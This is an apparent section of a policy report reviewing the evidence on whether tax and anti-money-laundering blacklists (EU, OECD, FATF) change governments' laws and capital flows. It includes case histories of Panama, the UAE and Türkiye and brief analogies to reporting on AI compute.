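In September 2016 the European Commission scored 160 non-EU jurisdictions on their economic ties with the EU, their financial activity and their stability, giving lower scores to those that ranked higher. It selected the jurisdictions that scored below 60 for ties, 40 for financial activity and 70 for stability, except the least developed countries and five European states that already had transparency agreements with the EU. A jurisdiction with scores of 59, 39 and 69 would therefore be selected, while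 a very similar one with 61, 41 and 71 would not. If their rules differ a few years later, the EU's attention is the likely reason. Economists call this kind of comparison a regression discontinuity design.

Collin ran the comparison twice, once with all three scores combined (about 68 jurisdictions near the cutoff) and once with only the stability score (about 42). The table shows how many percentage points crossing the cutoff added to the chance of each outcome, with standard errors in parentheses. The true effect probably lies within two standard errors of the estimate. The Inclusive Framework, in the second row, is the OECD-led body whose membership the EU checks under criterion 3.1.

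| Outcome | All three scores | Stability score only |
|---|---|---|
| On the EU list or the monitoring list in December 2017 | 60 (16) | 47 (25) |
| Member of the Inclusive Framework | 70 (25) | 118 (35) |
| Reviewed, with no harmful tax regime left | 57 (18) | 87 (31) |
| Rated at least Largely Compliant by the Global Forum | 56 (23) | 14 (35) |
| Committed to or signed the convention on tax assistance | 25 (28) | 3 (41) |
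| Committed to automatic exchange | −14 (25) | 25 (31) |
| Signed up to country-by-country reporting | 11 (24) | 21 (38) |

The firmest result is that selected jurisdictions joined the Inclusive Framework. Collin estimates that selection raised the probability of joining by 118 percentage points. An increase that large is impossible, but the statistical model does not cap its estimates at 100, so the figure is best read as "large". Collin also tested false cutoffs and found no consistent effect at them, which makes it more likely that the real cutoff mattered.

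The result for harmful tax regimes is weaker than it looks. A jurisdiction counted as a success only if EU or OECD officials had reviewed its regimes and found nothing harmful left. Selection led to more reviews, so part of the effect comes from the extra reviews. Collin also tested whether selected jurisdictions were more likely to have withdrawn a harmful regime after a review. The estimates were 6 percentage points for EU reviews (standard error 26) and 32 for OECD reviews (standard error 29), so neither is distinguishable from zero.

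The Global Forum rating matters most for information sharing. Selection seems to have improved it by 56 points in one version but by only 14 in the other, where the standard error is more than twice the estimate. The remaining rows show no clear effect.

With so few jurisdictions, though, finding "no clear effect" is weak evidence. Collin calculates that the comparison could reliably detect only effects of at least about 50 to 65 points on the average scores in each policy area. If the EU's pressure had led one government in three to reform, this method would probably have missed it. The comparison also doesn't cover the big financial centers well. Half of the jurisdictions within ten points of the cutoff had a yearly income per person below about $4,200. Places further inside the cutoff had closer ties with the EU and may have responded more.

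Pressure on the comparison group could also hide an effect of EU listing. At the end of 2019, the Dutch list named 15 jurisdictions that were not on the EU list, and such national lists may have put pressure on jurisdictions that the EU had not pressured.

### Members before the list existed

Collin also tracked Inclusive Framework membership in 212 jurisdictions. Between the months before screening and the end of the series two years later, membership rose 30 points more among selected jurisdictions than among the others, with a standard error of 4.5. Among jurisdictions near the cutoffs, the difference was 20 or 35 points, depending on the score used. Because the Inclusive Framework first met in mid-2016, there are only a few months of data from before screening to check whether the two groups had similar membership trends. Collin therefore treats the estimate as indicative.

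By Collin's rough calculation, the EU brought in about 17 of the 137 members. This treats the 30 points as a 30% increase in the number of selected jurisdictions that joined. If instead 30% of the 81 jurisdictions the EU selected joined because of it, the number would be closer to 24. Either way, a tax list that threatened only modest penalties noticeably enlarged an international body.

Screening and the prospect of a list evidently led some governments to join before any jurisdiction had been listed. By the summer of 2017, months before the EU published its first list, selected jurisdictions had already joined at a much higher rate than unselected ones. Even the selected jurisdictions that ended up on neither list joined at a rate 17 percentage points higher than unselected jurisdictions.

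Joining a body is easier than changing a tax system. *The Impact of Tax Blacklisting* (Collin 2023) examined whether the members had followed through, and found evidence of only limited improvement in tax rules four years after the first list. By then, the European Commission had claimed that its listing requirements had eliminated over 120 harmful regimes worldwide. Collin's earlier paper explains why nobody can confirm such a figure. Reviewers never looked at many of the jurisdictions that the EU did not select, so there is no record of how many harmful regimes those jurisdictions dropped unprompted.

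Lists on other subjects have changed laws too. Collin cites Morse's finding that countries on the FATF grey list became more likely to change their criminal law, and a similar finding by Kelley and Simmons (2015) for countries named in the US State Department's yearly report on human trafficking. A parliament can pass a criminal statute in a few months, so these findings are a better guide to whether a host state would pass a compute-reporting law than to whether the reports would be complete.

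### What voters say

A government may also change its rules because voters want it to. In February 2022, Arel-Bundock and colleagues tested whether the threat of blacklisting affects what voters want, using about 1,200 Swiss respondents. Everyone read that politicians and activists had asked the EU to blacklist Switzerland. One randomly chosen group then read that being listed would hurt the country's reputation, another read that it would expose multinationals in Switzerland to major economic sanctions, and a control group read nothing more. They all rated, from 0 to 10, their support for the government ending its remaining tax benefits for international businesses to avoid the list.

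The warning about reputation raised support by 0.79 points and the warning about sanctions by 0.71. Both effects are statistically significant but imprecisely estimated, and each is only about a fifth of the typical spread between respondents. Random assignment makes this comparison cleaner than any that researchers can make between whole countries. But people answered right after reading one sentence about a listing that had not happened, and opponents of reform had no chance to reply. The experiment shows that such warnings can move some voters, but not that this would be enough to change the law.

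### Companies lose value

Rusina (2020) studied how the share prices of companies with subsidiaries in the 17 listed jurisdictions moved when the EU published its first list on 5 December 2017. Listing carried few penalties at the time. The sample covered 13,149 non-financial companies from about 100 countries, all with foreign subsidiaries, and 2,031 of them had at least one subsidiary in a listed jurisdiction.

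Rusina estimated how each company's shares normally moved with the market and subtracted that from their actual movement over five trading days, starting the day before publication. Companies with subsidiaries in listed countries did 0.56% worse than the rest, a loss of $56 million for a company worth $10 billion. When Rusina matched them with companies from the same country that had a similar number of foreign subsidiaries, the gap shrank to 0.34%. Both differences are statistically significant.

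Laffitte and Montagner report that the list reduced the companies' total market value by 56 billion dollars. They compare this with an estimated loss of at least 112 billion from the announcement of the global minimum tax. If the 56 billion figure is right, a list with hardly any penalties cost shareholders up to half as much as a major tax reform.

There are reasons to doubt the total, which uses the returns before matching, and all the results rest on a single week. About 40% of the listed subsidiaries were in South Korea, an industrial economy that most people would not call a tax haven and that the EU took off the list the following month. Any other news that week about companies doing business in Korea could have affected the result. But prices fell most for companies that already avoided a lot of tax, and more for retailers than for others, which fits fears of audits and angry customers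 better than it fits bad news from Korea.

The loss fell on shareholders, many of them in rich countries, rather than on the listed governments. It would put pressure on those governments only if the companies then pulled out. Laffitte and Montagner checked French tax and ownership records for signs that firms had done so. France has had its own blacklist since 2010, and about 15% of the French firms in their data had ownership links to a place on it. When they kept the set of places fixed, the share of firms with such links did not fall over the following years. The share fell only when they used each year's list, because France had removed some places from it. The data therefore show no sign of an exodus, though there is no comparison group. They also count links rather than money, so a firm that kept its subsidiary but emptied it would look unchanged.

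The result was very different in Ecuador, which in 2015 put a surtax on companies whose ultimate owners were in a blacklisted jurisdiction. Brounstein and colleagues (2025), whose work Laffitte and Montagner summarize, found that companies switched almost completely to owners elsewhere. The companies also reported higher profits and owed more tax, so the change went beyond new names in the ownership register. Ecuador was taxing companies within its own borders for a feature that their owners could change fairly cheaply. The result is good evidence that a well-aimed penalty works on companies, as the fall in Dutch payments to low-tax countries also suggests, but it doesn't show how the blacklisted governments responded.

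### Direct investment after EU listing

Two studies of the EU list reach opposite conclusions about investment. Dong, Ge and Tan (2025), in *The Impact of the EU Tax Blacklist on Cross-Border Direct Investment*, used data for 2014 to 2023 and found that listing reduced direct investment into listed jurisdictions by 20.86%, which they call significant. The reduction was larger for tax-motivated investment, and investors from outside the EU also invested less. This last finding is the most useful for comparing the three accounts of how listing works, because EU penalties do not apply to an investor in, say, Canada. Reputation or caution must have played some part, unless those investors were routing their money through the EU.

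*Tax Havens and Reputational Costs* (DePaul, Murphy and Vernon, 2022), a preliminary draft from the University of Connecticut, found that investment from the EU did not fall in places after the EU named them. If anything, those places received relatively more than places the EU had not named. The paper compared the two groups before and after the naming, using OECD figures on investment between 13,417 pairs of countries from 2013 to 2020.

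Differences in design could explain much of the disagreement. DePaul and colleagues' data end in 2020, before the EU's common tax penalties began, so they cover years when listing mostly affected a place's reputation. Dong and colleagues' data cover three more years, all with penalties. DePaul and colleagues also count places on the much longer monitoring list as listed, so their average mostly describes places that faced no penalties. If both studies are right, reputation alone had little effect on investment and penalties had more. But penalties cannot fully explain the difference if non-EU investors also left, and the two teams may simply have used different data.

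I wouldn't put much weight on the decimals in 20.86%, because the list has only around ten to twenty places on it at a time, and one large jurisdiction can shift the average a good deal. Collin also found no significant response in data on direct investment and offshore deposits up to about 2020, which is consistent with either a late effect or no effect.

DePaul and colleagues did find that listed places received fewer tourists from the EU, in data on 6,580 pairs of countries from 2013 to 2019. The drop was larger for places that depend on tourism. They attribute it to damaged reputations, although few tourists probably check a tax list before booking a holiday. Hurricanes could also explain the drop. They devastated several Caribbean islands in 2017, and the EU gave eight jurisdictions there extra time as a result, so some islands were listed while they were struggling to reopen. The hurricane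 explanation would be weaker if tourists from outside the EU kept coming to the same islands.

### Earlier lists and the FATF grey list

Early research on older lists found little or no effect. Kudrle (2009) measured the share of the world's offshore banking held by each of 38 tax havens between 2000 and 2007, when the OECD and the FATF were both naming jurisdictions. According to Lagarda and Verastegui's *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (2026), the study found little systematic evidence of an effect. Balakina and colleagues (2017) used banking data for 126 countries from 1996 to 2014 and found no significant change in flows to blacklisted places, according to the Tax Observatory's *Tax evasion by individuals*.

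In the International Monetary Fund study *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) found that the FATF grey list caused a "large and statistically significant reduction in capital inflows". They used machine learning to choose which other influences on capital flows to control for. People often rely on this kind of result to argue that banks enforce lists without being told to.

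Lagarda and Verastegui, at the Inter-American Development Bank, studied the same question with quarterly instead of annual data. They cover 86 countries, 45 of which the FATF grey-listed at some point. They compare a country's flows around the time of listing with an estimate of what those flows would otherwise have been, based on the country's own history, other countries in the same quarter, and many economic conditions.

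| Flow | Change around grey-listing (% of quarterly GDP) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Bank inflows | −1.75 | 0.31 |
| Capital inflows | −2.27 | 0.19 |
| Capital outflows | +1.78 | 0.25 |
| Foreign-exchange inflows | −0.94 | 3.38 |

A country with a yearly GDP of 40 billion dollars, or about 10 billion a quarter, would receive about 175 million dollars less through its banks in each quarter around the listing. Lagarda and Verastegui put the total cost over a full year at about 1% of GDP, counting both lower inflows and higher outflows. Developing countries lose roughly twice as much as advanced economies. The foreign-exchange estimate is too imprecise to use.

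Lagarda and Verastegui also find that inflows drop by 1.2 to 1.4 points in the quarter when the FATF publishes its decision. They attribute this to the automated tables of country risk that many banks keep and update only when the official list appears. A change in the table can trigger extra checks on every payment, which would account for a sudden drop on publication even when everybody expected the listing. An earlier study of bank payment messages by Collin and others, which they cite, is consistent with this explanation. It found that grey-listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments but did not consistently send fewer.

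I have two statistical reservations about these estimates. First, the simplest version of the model, with few controls, shows no significant effect, and the effect appears only as controls are added. Second, some of the most important controls are US interest rates, which are the same for every country in a given quarter. They should be unnecessary in a model that already compares countries within the same quarter. Other versions of the analysis give similar answers, which is reassuring. But Case-Ruchala and Nance, who studied the same list, conclude that investors rely on information beyond the FATF's announcements, and Lagarda and Verastegui acknowledge that results in this field depend on which countries researchers include and how they define a listing.

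When a country leaves the FATF's grey list, only 40% to 70% of the lost flows return, probably because banks are slow to reopen relationships they have closed. This gives a first empirical estimate of how many customers in the decision test do not come back after a reform, although it is based on the FATF's list, not the EU's.

### Where the money goes

A tax authority gains little if money leaves a listed haven for another haven. After 2009, many havens signed treaties to exchange tax information on request, under pressure from the large economies. Johannesen and Zucman (2014) followed bank deposits in havens and found that owners tended to move their money to havens that had no treaty with their own country rather than bring it home. The least cooperative havens gained customers, as the model of the last haven predicts.

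Later work found similar effects. *Hide seek hide* (2024) uses a measure of financial secrecy for 2011 to 2019, a period that includes the start of automatic exchange. It found that when some places became more open, investors moved assets to places that had stayed secretive or become relatively more secretive. The effect was stronger for assets from poorer countries, whose tax authorities are least able to pursue them. Dong and colleagues found that the EU list also redirected some investment, but to compliant tax havens inside the EU. Tax authorities can at least request information about that money, though the shift also lends some support to the complaint that the list benefits the EU's own havens.

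Some owners can go unreported without moving their wealth. *When Bankers Become Informants* (Bomare and Collin, 2025) uses leaked account data from a bank on the Isle of Man, most of whose relevant customers lived in countries that take part in automatic exchange. The rules did not require the bank to review and report 81% of the wealth held by residents of participating countries. Clients at greater risk of being reported closed their accounts early. The data cover only one bank, which may be unusual because its data leaked, but they give an idea of what the OECD's count of 171 million reported accounts could be missing. The Spanish dentist could use a compliant bank in a well-rated jurisdiction and still go unreported.

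Compute would probably move less easily than deposits, because a data center takes years to build, while a bank transfer takes a day. Customers could move faster, since a developer can end a rental contract in one country and sign one in another as soon as there is spare capacity. If members listed one host state, the first thing to watch would be rents and bookings in the other host states.

### Reform before listing

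Several of these studies share a problem that more data will not fix, because the jurisdictions with the most to lose from being listed may reform to avoid it. Suppose the EU warns 40 jurisdictions. Thirty would each lose 100 million euros a year if listed, so they reform in time. The other ten have little to lose and are listed. A researcher who measures investment in those ten finds almost no change and concludes that listing is harmless, even though the threat of listing led the other thirty to change their laws.

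Something like this happened in 2017, when the EU told 41 jurisdictions that they faced the blacklist and 17 ended up on it, according to DePaul and colleagues. The others had not necessarily reformed, since a promise to do so was enough to stay off the list, but the 17 were not a random sample of the 41. The opposite error is also possible. A government in a political or economic crisis may be too busy to answer the EU's letters while investors are leaving for other reasons, and researchers may then wrongly attribute their departure to the list.

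Collin's cutoff design is the best answer so far because it measures the effect of being selected, which happens before any of this sorting. If the places with most to lose had reformed early, they would have raised the average for selected jurisdictions, so Collin argues that large hidden reforms don't explain the weak results. I think this is right, but the design could detect only large effects, and only near the cutoff. It could have missed moderate early reform by rich financial centers, where Sharman's account would lead us to expect it.

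The FATF studies have a similar problem, because the FATF's assessors visit a country many months before the decision and banks may start to withdraw during that time. A study that compares the quarters just before and just after publication misses any earlier withdrawals. Lagarda and Verastegui find somewhat larger effects when they date the event from the first announcement, so some of the loss comes early.

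### Why the results clash

| Study | List | Period | Money measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kudrle | OECD and FATF | 2000–2007 | Banking in 38 havens | No consistent effect |
| Balakina and colleagues | FATF | 1996–2014 | Bank flows | No significant change |
| DePaul and colleagues | EU list and monitoring list | 2013–2020 | Direct investment | No fall |
| Dong and colleagues | EU list | 2014–2023 | Direct investment | Fall of about a fifth |
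| Lagarda and Verastegui | FATF grey list | 2000–2024 | Quarterly bank and capital inflows | Fall of roughly 1% to 3% of quarterly GDP |

The two studies in the table that find losses are the most recent, and they look at lists backed by tax penalties, in the EU's case, and by bank compliance systems, in the FATF's. The OECD's 2000 list had neither, so Kudrle's result is fair evidence about naming alone but poor evidence about naming with consequences. Both Kudrle and Balakina and colleagues also used yearly data, which may have hidden short drops. The explanation I find most convincing is that consequences make the difference, but the studies don't prove this, because the methods changed along with the lists.

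The effect of a list also depends on which places are on it. FATF grey-listing has reached ordinary economies whose companies and households need foreign banks every day. Much of the EU list consists of small islands, and Laffitte and Montagner calculate that the listed jurisdictions account for only about 1% of the profits that multinationals report outside their home countries. If a fifth of those profits left, only 0.2% of all foreign profits would move, which is too little to show up in any global statistic. Collin's 2023 paper finds no clear effect on offshore wealth or shifted profits, and likewise attributes this to the fact that most of the places that hold them were never targeted.

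So a list can succeed with every jurisdiction it names and still barely reduce the underlying problem. For compute, the corresponding figure would be the share of the world's AI chips in the states that members were willing to list.

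## Case histories: states that gave way, resisted or were spared

Statistical studies can estimate what a list changes on average, but they seldom show why a particular government acted. Case histories can show the order of events and, where ministers explained their decisions, some of their motives. They can't show how often lists work, because the best-documented cases tend to be unusual and nobody knows what Panama, for example, would have done without pressure from the EU. Comparison with a neighbor that received the same demand can sometimes give a rough idea.

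### The OECD campaign, 2000 to 2009

Six places, including Bermuda and the Cayman Islands, stayed off the OECD's June 2000 list of 35 tax havens by promising reforms. The 35 had until July 2001 to make similar promises or face coordinated penalties. The OECD gave its own members until April 2003 to remove their harmful tax regimes. Switzerland and Luxembourg, both members, had abstained when the OECD adopted the project in 1998, and they kept their bank secrecy.

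The small states on the list objected that the OECD was treating them more harshly than its own members. If the Bahamas opened its bank records and Switzerland did not, customers could move their money to Zurich, and an OECD member would profit from a reform the OECD had forced on the Bahamas. Some governments therefore made their promises conditional. The Isle of Man agreed to exchange information only if OECD members did the same. This condition protected it from having to reform alone, but also meant that a single OECD member's refusal could release it from its promise.

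The argument had much more effect once the United States took it up. In May 2001 Paul O'Neill, Treasury secretary in the new Bush administration, said the US would not support efforts to dictate other countries' tax rates or tax systems, although it still wanted foreign help in enforcing its own tax laws. Free-market campaigners in Washington had lobbied against the OECD project, and Black members of Congress had warned that it would hurt Caribbean economies. In November the OECD narrowed its demands. It would judge havens only on transparency and information exchange, without asking whether their companies did any real business there, and would not penalize them before it penalized its own members.

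Most havens then made promises, which had become easy to make. By April 2002 only seven places were still refusing: Andorra, Liechtenstein, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Monaco, Nauru and Vanuatu. The coordinated penalties were never imposed. Sharman argues that the havens won largely through persuasion. They did supply the argument, but the OECD gave way only after its largest member had withdrawn its support, so the case is at least as good evidence that a list needs the support of the strongest members.

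By 2009, governments were backing the push for countries to exchange tax information. The financial crisis had left them short of money, and investigators in Germany and the United States had exposed tax evasion by clients of banks in Liechtenstein and Switzerland. In March 2009, about three weeks before leaders of the G20 group of large economies met in London, Switzerland, Austria and Luxembourg announced that they would accept the OECD standard on exchanging tax information. None of the three was on an OECD blacklist, so the most likely reason is that they feared what the summit would decide.

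The G20 wanted every haven to sign at least 12 exchange agreements. Under threat of blacklisting, havens signed more than 300 before the end of the year, by Johannesen and Zucman's count. But the test counted an agreement whether or not the partner had any use for it. Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway, Sweden, Greenland and the Faroe Islands negotiated together, so a haven could get seven of its twelve agreements from one set of talks, even if few people from the Faroe Islands had accounts there. Lips and Cobham (2017), in *Paradise lost*, call the criterion so weak that the list was empty within days. If a compute agreement counted reports without checking them, host states could likewise satisfy it with reports of little use.

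The OECD also made an exception in the 2009 exercise, when it put China in its top group and used a footnote to leave out Hong Kong and Macau, which had only promised to adopt the standard.

### Panama, 2017 to 2026

Panama promised in 2002 to exchange information but did not reach the required twelve agreements until 2011. After the Panama Papers, the 2016 leak from one of its law firms, it signed the multilateral convention on tax assistance later that year and began automatic exchange in 2018. By then its dispute with the EU had started.

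| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2017 | The EU puts Panama on its first list |
| January 2018 | Panama leaves the list after promising reforms |
| February 2020 | The EU lists it again, after the Global Forum rates it Partially Compliant |
| October 2021 | The EU adds a second complaint, about the exemption for foreign income |
| October 2024 | Panama's president threatens to restrict European companies in public tenders |
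| April 2026 | Panama sends the EU a draft law on the exemption |
| October 2026 | Panama moves to the monitoring list |
| January 2027 | The new law is due to take effect |

The second complaint was harder to settle. Panama has a territorial tax system, which taxes only what companies earn inside the country. In 2021 it was the only one of six governments that refused to change its exemption.

Two of the other five, Costa Rica and Uruguay, also have territorial systems. Uruguay changed its rules without going on the blacklist. Costa Rica missed its deadline, went on the list in February 2023 and came off that October after amending its law. Costa Rica thus complied within eight months of being listed, while Panama resisted much the same rule for about five years. In the terms of the decision test, Panama probably gained more from staying outside, because registering companies for foreigners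 is an important business there and much less so in Costa Rica.

Panama could eventually meet the EU's demands without giving up its territorial tax system. The Rio Times' *EU keeps Panama on tax haven blacklist* reports that the government took Costa Rica and Uruguay as models because they had kept territorial taxation while tightening their rules enough to satisfy the EU. That compromise had been open to Panama since 2021, so impossible demands can't have caused the long delay.

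Politics and timing explain part of the delay. President José Raúl Mulino took office in July 2024, and leaving such lists was a priority for his government, according to LatinNews' *Panama remains on EU tax haven list* (2026). The penalties had also grown. Germany named Panama in its first regulation under the act against tax havens, in December 2021, but under the act's timetable German companies lost their deductions only from January 2025. The full German penalty therefore began nearly five years after the EU listing and 15 months before Panama produced its draft law. This timing is consistent with the penalties having mattered, but also with almost any explanation based on the change of president.

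Mulino also tried to pressure the EU. LatinNews reports that he first threatened to restrict European companies in public tenders in October 2024 and, after the EU kept Panama on the list in February 2026, said the restrictions would stay. Like the EU's own penalties, these would fall first on companies. There is no sign that the threat helped Panama get off the list early. The EU kept it on the list for another two years, and Vietnam came off at the same time without making threats.

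The last stage took less than six months. According to the Council of the EU, Panama sent its draft law on 13 April 2026 and had until 30 June to pass the final version. The EU removed Panama from the blacklist on 9 October.

Luis Moreno, an economist with the campaign group Global Alliance for Tax Justice, told Cota that Panama came off the list because it had acted on various recommendations after the Panama Papers, including the OECD's on transparency. The leak may well explain the reforms of 2016 to 2018. But five years after the leak, Panama refused to change its exemption, so the EU's demand and the government's stated wish to leave the list better explain its later reform.

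The Forum still has to judge Panama's accounting records and its answers to information requests. La Prensa's *Panamá sale de la lista de paraísos fiscales de la Unión Europea* (2026) reports that the finance ministry has asked the Forum to visit by the middle of 2027. The EU took Panama off its list nearly three months before the new law takes effect.

### The United Arab Emirates, 2017 to 2025

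The Emirates is a better guide than Panama to how a rich host state might behave, because it has large data centers, buys many AI chips and doesn't need EU development money.

The EU put the United Arab Emirates, like Panama, on its first tax blacklist in December 2017, and removed the Emirates seven weeks later in return for promises of reform. The Emirates had almost no corporate tax, and the EU wanted a law requiring companies there to do real business locally. The Emirates missed the deadline at the end of 2018. EU ministers listed the country again in March 2019, although Italy argued against it until shortly before the decision, according to press reports at the time. The Emirati cabinet issued the rules at the end of April. They covered activities such as banking, shipping, holding companies and intellectual property, and required companies to show that they had suitable staff, spending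 and premises in the country. After some amendments to the rules, the EU removed the Emirates from the list in October.

The rules came about seven weeks after the second listing, which strongly suggests that the listing sped them up, even if officials were already drafting them. The Emirates also gave up fairly little by adopting them, because many companies in Dubai have real offices and the rules did not tax anyone. In 2023 the Emirates introduced a corporate tax of 9%, with a zero rate for qualifying income in its free zones, but by then the global minimum tax had given it a separate reason to do so.

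Assessors from the Financial Action Task Force reported in 2020 that the Emirates prosecuted few money-laundering cases for a financial center of its size. In March 2022 the Task Force put the country on its grey list and asked for results as well as laws: more investigations and prosecutions, more requests to foreign authorities, and better detection of sanctions evasion. The government, which had set up a central office to coordinate the work, fined more companies and cooperated more with foreign police. In December 2023 it extradited Sanjay Shah, a British trader whom Denmark accused of defrauding its tax authority of more than a billion dollars. The Task Force's assessors visited in January 2024, and it removed the Emirates from the grey list in February.

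The Emirates took about seven months to get off the EU's tax list and nearly two years to get off the grey list. Parties to a compute agreement should expect a similar gap between passing a reporting law and producing complete reports. The case also fits poorly with the claim that grey-listing works by driving money out, because Dubai's property market boomed throughout. The government may have feared losses that did not come, or it may have cared about its reputation with banks for other reasons.

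Diplomacy seems to have affected the timing more than the content. In April 2024 the European Parliament blocked the Commission's first attempt to remove the Emirates from the EU's separate money-laundering list, partly over concerns about evasion of sanctions on Russia. The Commission tried again in June 2025, shortly after the EU and the Emirates opened free-trade talks, and this time the Parliament allowed the removal, along with Panama's. Critics suspected a trade bargain. The talks don't prove one, but the Emirates had completed the Task Force's program before both attempts, so politics probably contributed to the different outcome.

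### Türkiye and the missing member state

In February 2020 EU ministers gave Türkiye until the end of that year to exchange account data automatically with every member state. A year later six member states were still waiting, according to the Council of the EU. Ministers asked Türkiye to commit itself by 31 May 2021, start the six missing exchanges by 30 June and send the data for 2019 by 1 September. On 19 May Türkiye promised to exchange data with every member state with which it had diplomatic relations.

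That wording left out Cyprus, an EU member that Türkiye does not recognize. Since October 2022 the Council has complained about only "one Member State", which it doesn't name but which can only be Cyprus. From February 2021 to February 2026, eleven sets of Council conclusions called on Türkiye to complete its exchanges, and the last eight concerned only this gap. Türkiye stayed on the monitoring list throughout.

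International Tax Review's *Nine countries risk being added to EU blacklist* reported early criticism of the EU for giving Türkiye extra time when it had just blacklisted Dominica, a Caribbean island with about 70,000 people. The Council calls exchange with all member states a condition of the criterion, so it had grounds to list Türkiye after the first missed deadline. It has not explained why it held back. Türkiye is a NATO member, a large trading partner and the EU's partner in a deal on refugees, and ministers may have thought that a listing would do too much harm and still not make it recognize Cyprus.

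Sparing Türkiye partly worked. The number of missing exchanges fell from six to one within about 20 months, under no pressure stronger than the monitoring list and the possibility of harsher measures. The last exchange involves a dispute over recognition, which tax pressure is unlikely to settle. A compute agreement would face the same problem if a host state refused to recognize a member entitled to its reports, so it might be better for host states to send reports to a central office than to each member separately.

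### The United States and its territories

The EU's treatment of automatic exchange in February 2026 depended partly on who was failing to provide it.

| Jurisdiction | Automatic exchange with EU members | Status |
|---|---|---|
| American Samoa, Guam and the US Virgin Islands | None | Blacklist |
| Jordan and Montenegro | Have promised to correct their laws | Monitoring list |
| Türkiye | With all but one | Monitoring list |
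| United States | Under its own system, which gives less than it receives | Neither list |

The American system comes from the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act of 2010, known as FATCA. Foreign banks must report their American customers or face a 30% withholding tax on payments from the United States. Lips and Cobham explain that few banks can escape it because they need access to dollars. The United States promised some information in return, but its commitments are vague. The Obama administration asked Congress four years in a row for the power to provide as much information as it received, and Congress refused each time. Lips and Cobham cite research finding that FATCA increased foreign deposits in the United States.

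FATCA is one of the clearest cases of a penalty that worked, since it obtained information from banks all over the world. But it depended on the United States' control of something every bank needed, and it also helped the United States avoid the duties it imposed on others.

Lips and Cobham argue that the EU seems to have worded its transparency criteria so that the United States would pass. Until 2019 a jurisdiction needed to meet only two of the three criteria, and the United States met the two that don't concern automatic exchange. After that, the outcome would depend on a Global Forum assessment. Lips and Cobham doubted that the OECD would let such an important member fail, and predicted that the United States would stay off the list. It was still off in October 2026, when The Brussels Times printed the eight remaining names.

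The three territories have a weaker bargaining position and very little control over the problem. The Council of the EU acknowledges that they can't make international agreements themselves, so Guam depends on Washington for the information exchange that the EU demands of it. In December 2025 the US Treasury wrote that it had changed its agreements with Guam and the US Virgin Islands so that data on accounts there could be sent through the American treaty network. The EU called these steps significant, but the tax authorities still need to reach agreements before any data can be exchanged. Pressure on a territory can evidently influence the state responsible for it, though Guam and American Samoa had been on the list for eight years when the Treasury wrote.

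In 2019 the EU had backed down over some of the same territories. That February the Commission proposed a money-laundering list of 23 jurisdictions, including Saudi Arabia, Panama, Guam, American Samoa, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. About half were not on the Financial Action Task Force's lists, so for those the Commission was relying on its own judgment. The US Treasury rejected the list the same day and told American banks it did not expect them to take the list into account. Saudi Arabia lobbied EU governments directly. In March all 28 member states voted the proposal down, saying the process had not been transparent enough and had not respected the listed countries' right to be heard.

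The procedural complaint had some merit, because the countries had little chance to respond before the Commission named them. But a unanimous vote within a month, after protests from Washington and Riyadh, suggests that the names mattered more than the procedure. The Commission's next list, in May 2020, added only places that the Task Force had already named, and left out both Saudi Arabia and the American territories. This is the most discouraging of the cases for bringing host states into compute reporting, because the governments that would have had to enforce the list rejected it before it had cost anyone money.

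### The EU's own members

The EU does not screen its own members for the list. Shortly before the first list came out in December 2017, Lips and Cobham tried to work out which jurisdictions should be on it. They took the 92 that the Commission had selected and checked public records of ratings, treaties and memberships against the criteria on transparency and profit shifting. Only the Code of Conduct Group had the information needed to check the criterion on fair taxation, so Lips and Cobham used their own judgment for that one. They also excused poorer countries that failed only the OECD-based criteria, reasoning that those countries had no real say in writing them.

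| Test | Fail the criteria | Should go on the list |
|---|---|---|
| All three criteria | 60 | 41 |
| Without the fair taxation criterion | 47 | 28 |

The EU then blacklisted 17 and put another 47 on the monitoring list, 64 in all. Lips and Cobham counted 60 failures, which suggests that the EU's screening was about as strict as theirs, though the two lists may not name the same governments. The blacklist was much shorter mainly because so many governments could stay off it by making a promise. Cobham works for the Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against tax havens, but the 28 cases that rest on public records don't depend much on his opinions.

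They applied the same test to the EU's own members and found that six should be listed: Cyprus, Ireland, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, then still a member. They also repeat a leaked report that the UK had blocked warning letters to 12 of 53 jurisdictions and relented only when newspapers were about to publish the Paradise Papers, another leak of offshore records.

The European Commission has answered the charge of bias by saying the list deals with threats from outside the EU. Members already have to obey EU laws on tax avoidance, information exchange and state aid, and they review one another's tax measures through the Code of Conduct Group. The reply is partly convincing, because in 2016 the Commission ordered Ireland to recover 13 billion euros from Apple, and the EU's highest court upheld the order in 2024. The Code of Conduct Group has done nothing comparable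 to any listed island.

But the rules for members have gaps that the Group does not accept elsewhere. In 2026 Slovenia notified a special tax rate for investment funds. According to the Council of the EU, the Group decided not to assess the rate because it had never dealt with members' taxation of investment funds. Yet the Group had told the Bahamas, Bermuda, the British Virgin Islands and the Cayman Islands to reform their fund rules after reviewing them in 2018. The cases differ because the islands had to show that their funds had real activity, while Slovenia was setting a tax rate. Still, the Group had looked into funds in four island jurisdictions but not in Luxembourg, the largest fund center in Europe. In 2018 the Commission criticized seven members, including Ireland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, for rules that helped companies avoid tax.

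Much the same objection helped defeat the OECD's project in 2001, yet Costa Rica, Panama and the Emirates have changed their laws because of the EU list. In 2001 the United States took up the complaint and, as an OECD member, could weaken the project from within. No EU member has done that for the islands. An unfair list can apparently work for years as long as the states enforcing it stay united, although the listed states may do only the minimum required.

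### What officials told Casano

Casano (2026) argues in *The EU tax list through the experience of three African countries* that this has happened. The article focuses on Mauritius, Namibia and Seychelles, which the EU had asked to withdraw tax regimes. Casano interviewed 28 people for a wider project on 19 countries and territories, including Panama, the Emirates, Türkiye and the United States. The interviewees worked for non-EU governments, EU institutions, member states, the OECD, campaign groups or private companies.

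EU officials often described the list as a platform for dialogue, but governments outside the EU saw it as naming and shaming that restricted their choices on tax. Casano concludes that the list produces short-lived, unstable policy changes rather than a lasting commitment against harmful tax competition, because countries with little bargaining power do what they must to avoid the blacklist while their own priorities go unheard. Deadlines may add to this. A government normally has one year to keep a promise to reform. Developing countries without a financial center can have two, but not when the promise is to withdraw a tax regime, which may be the reform they find hardest.

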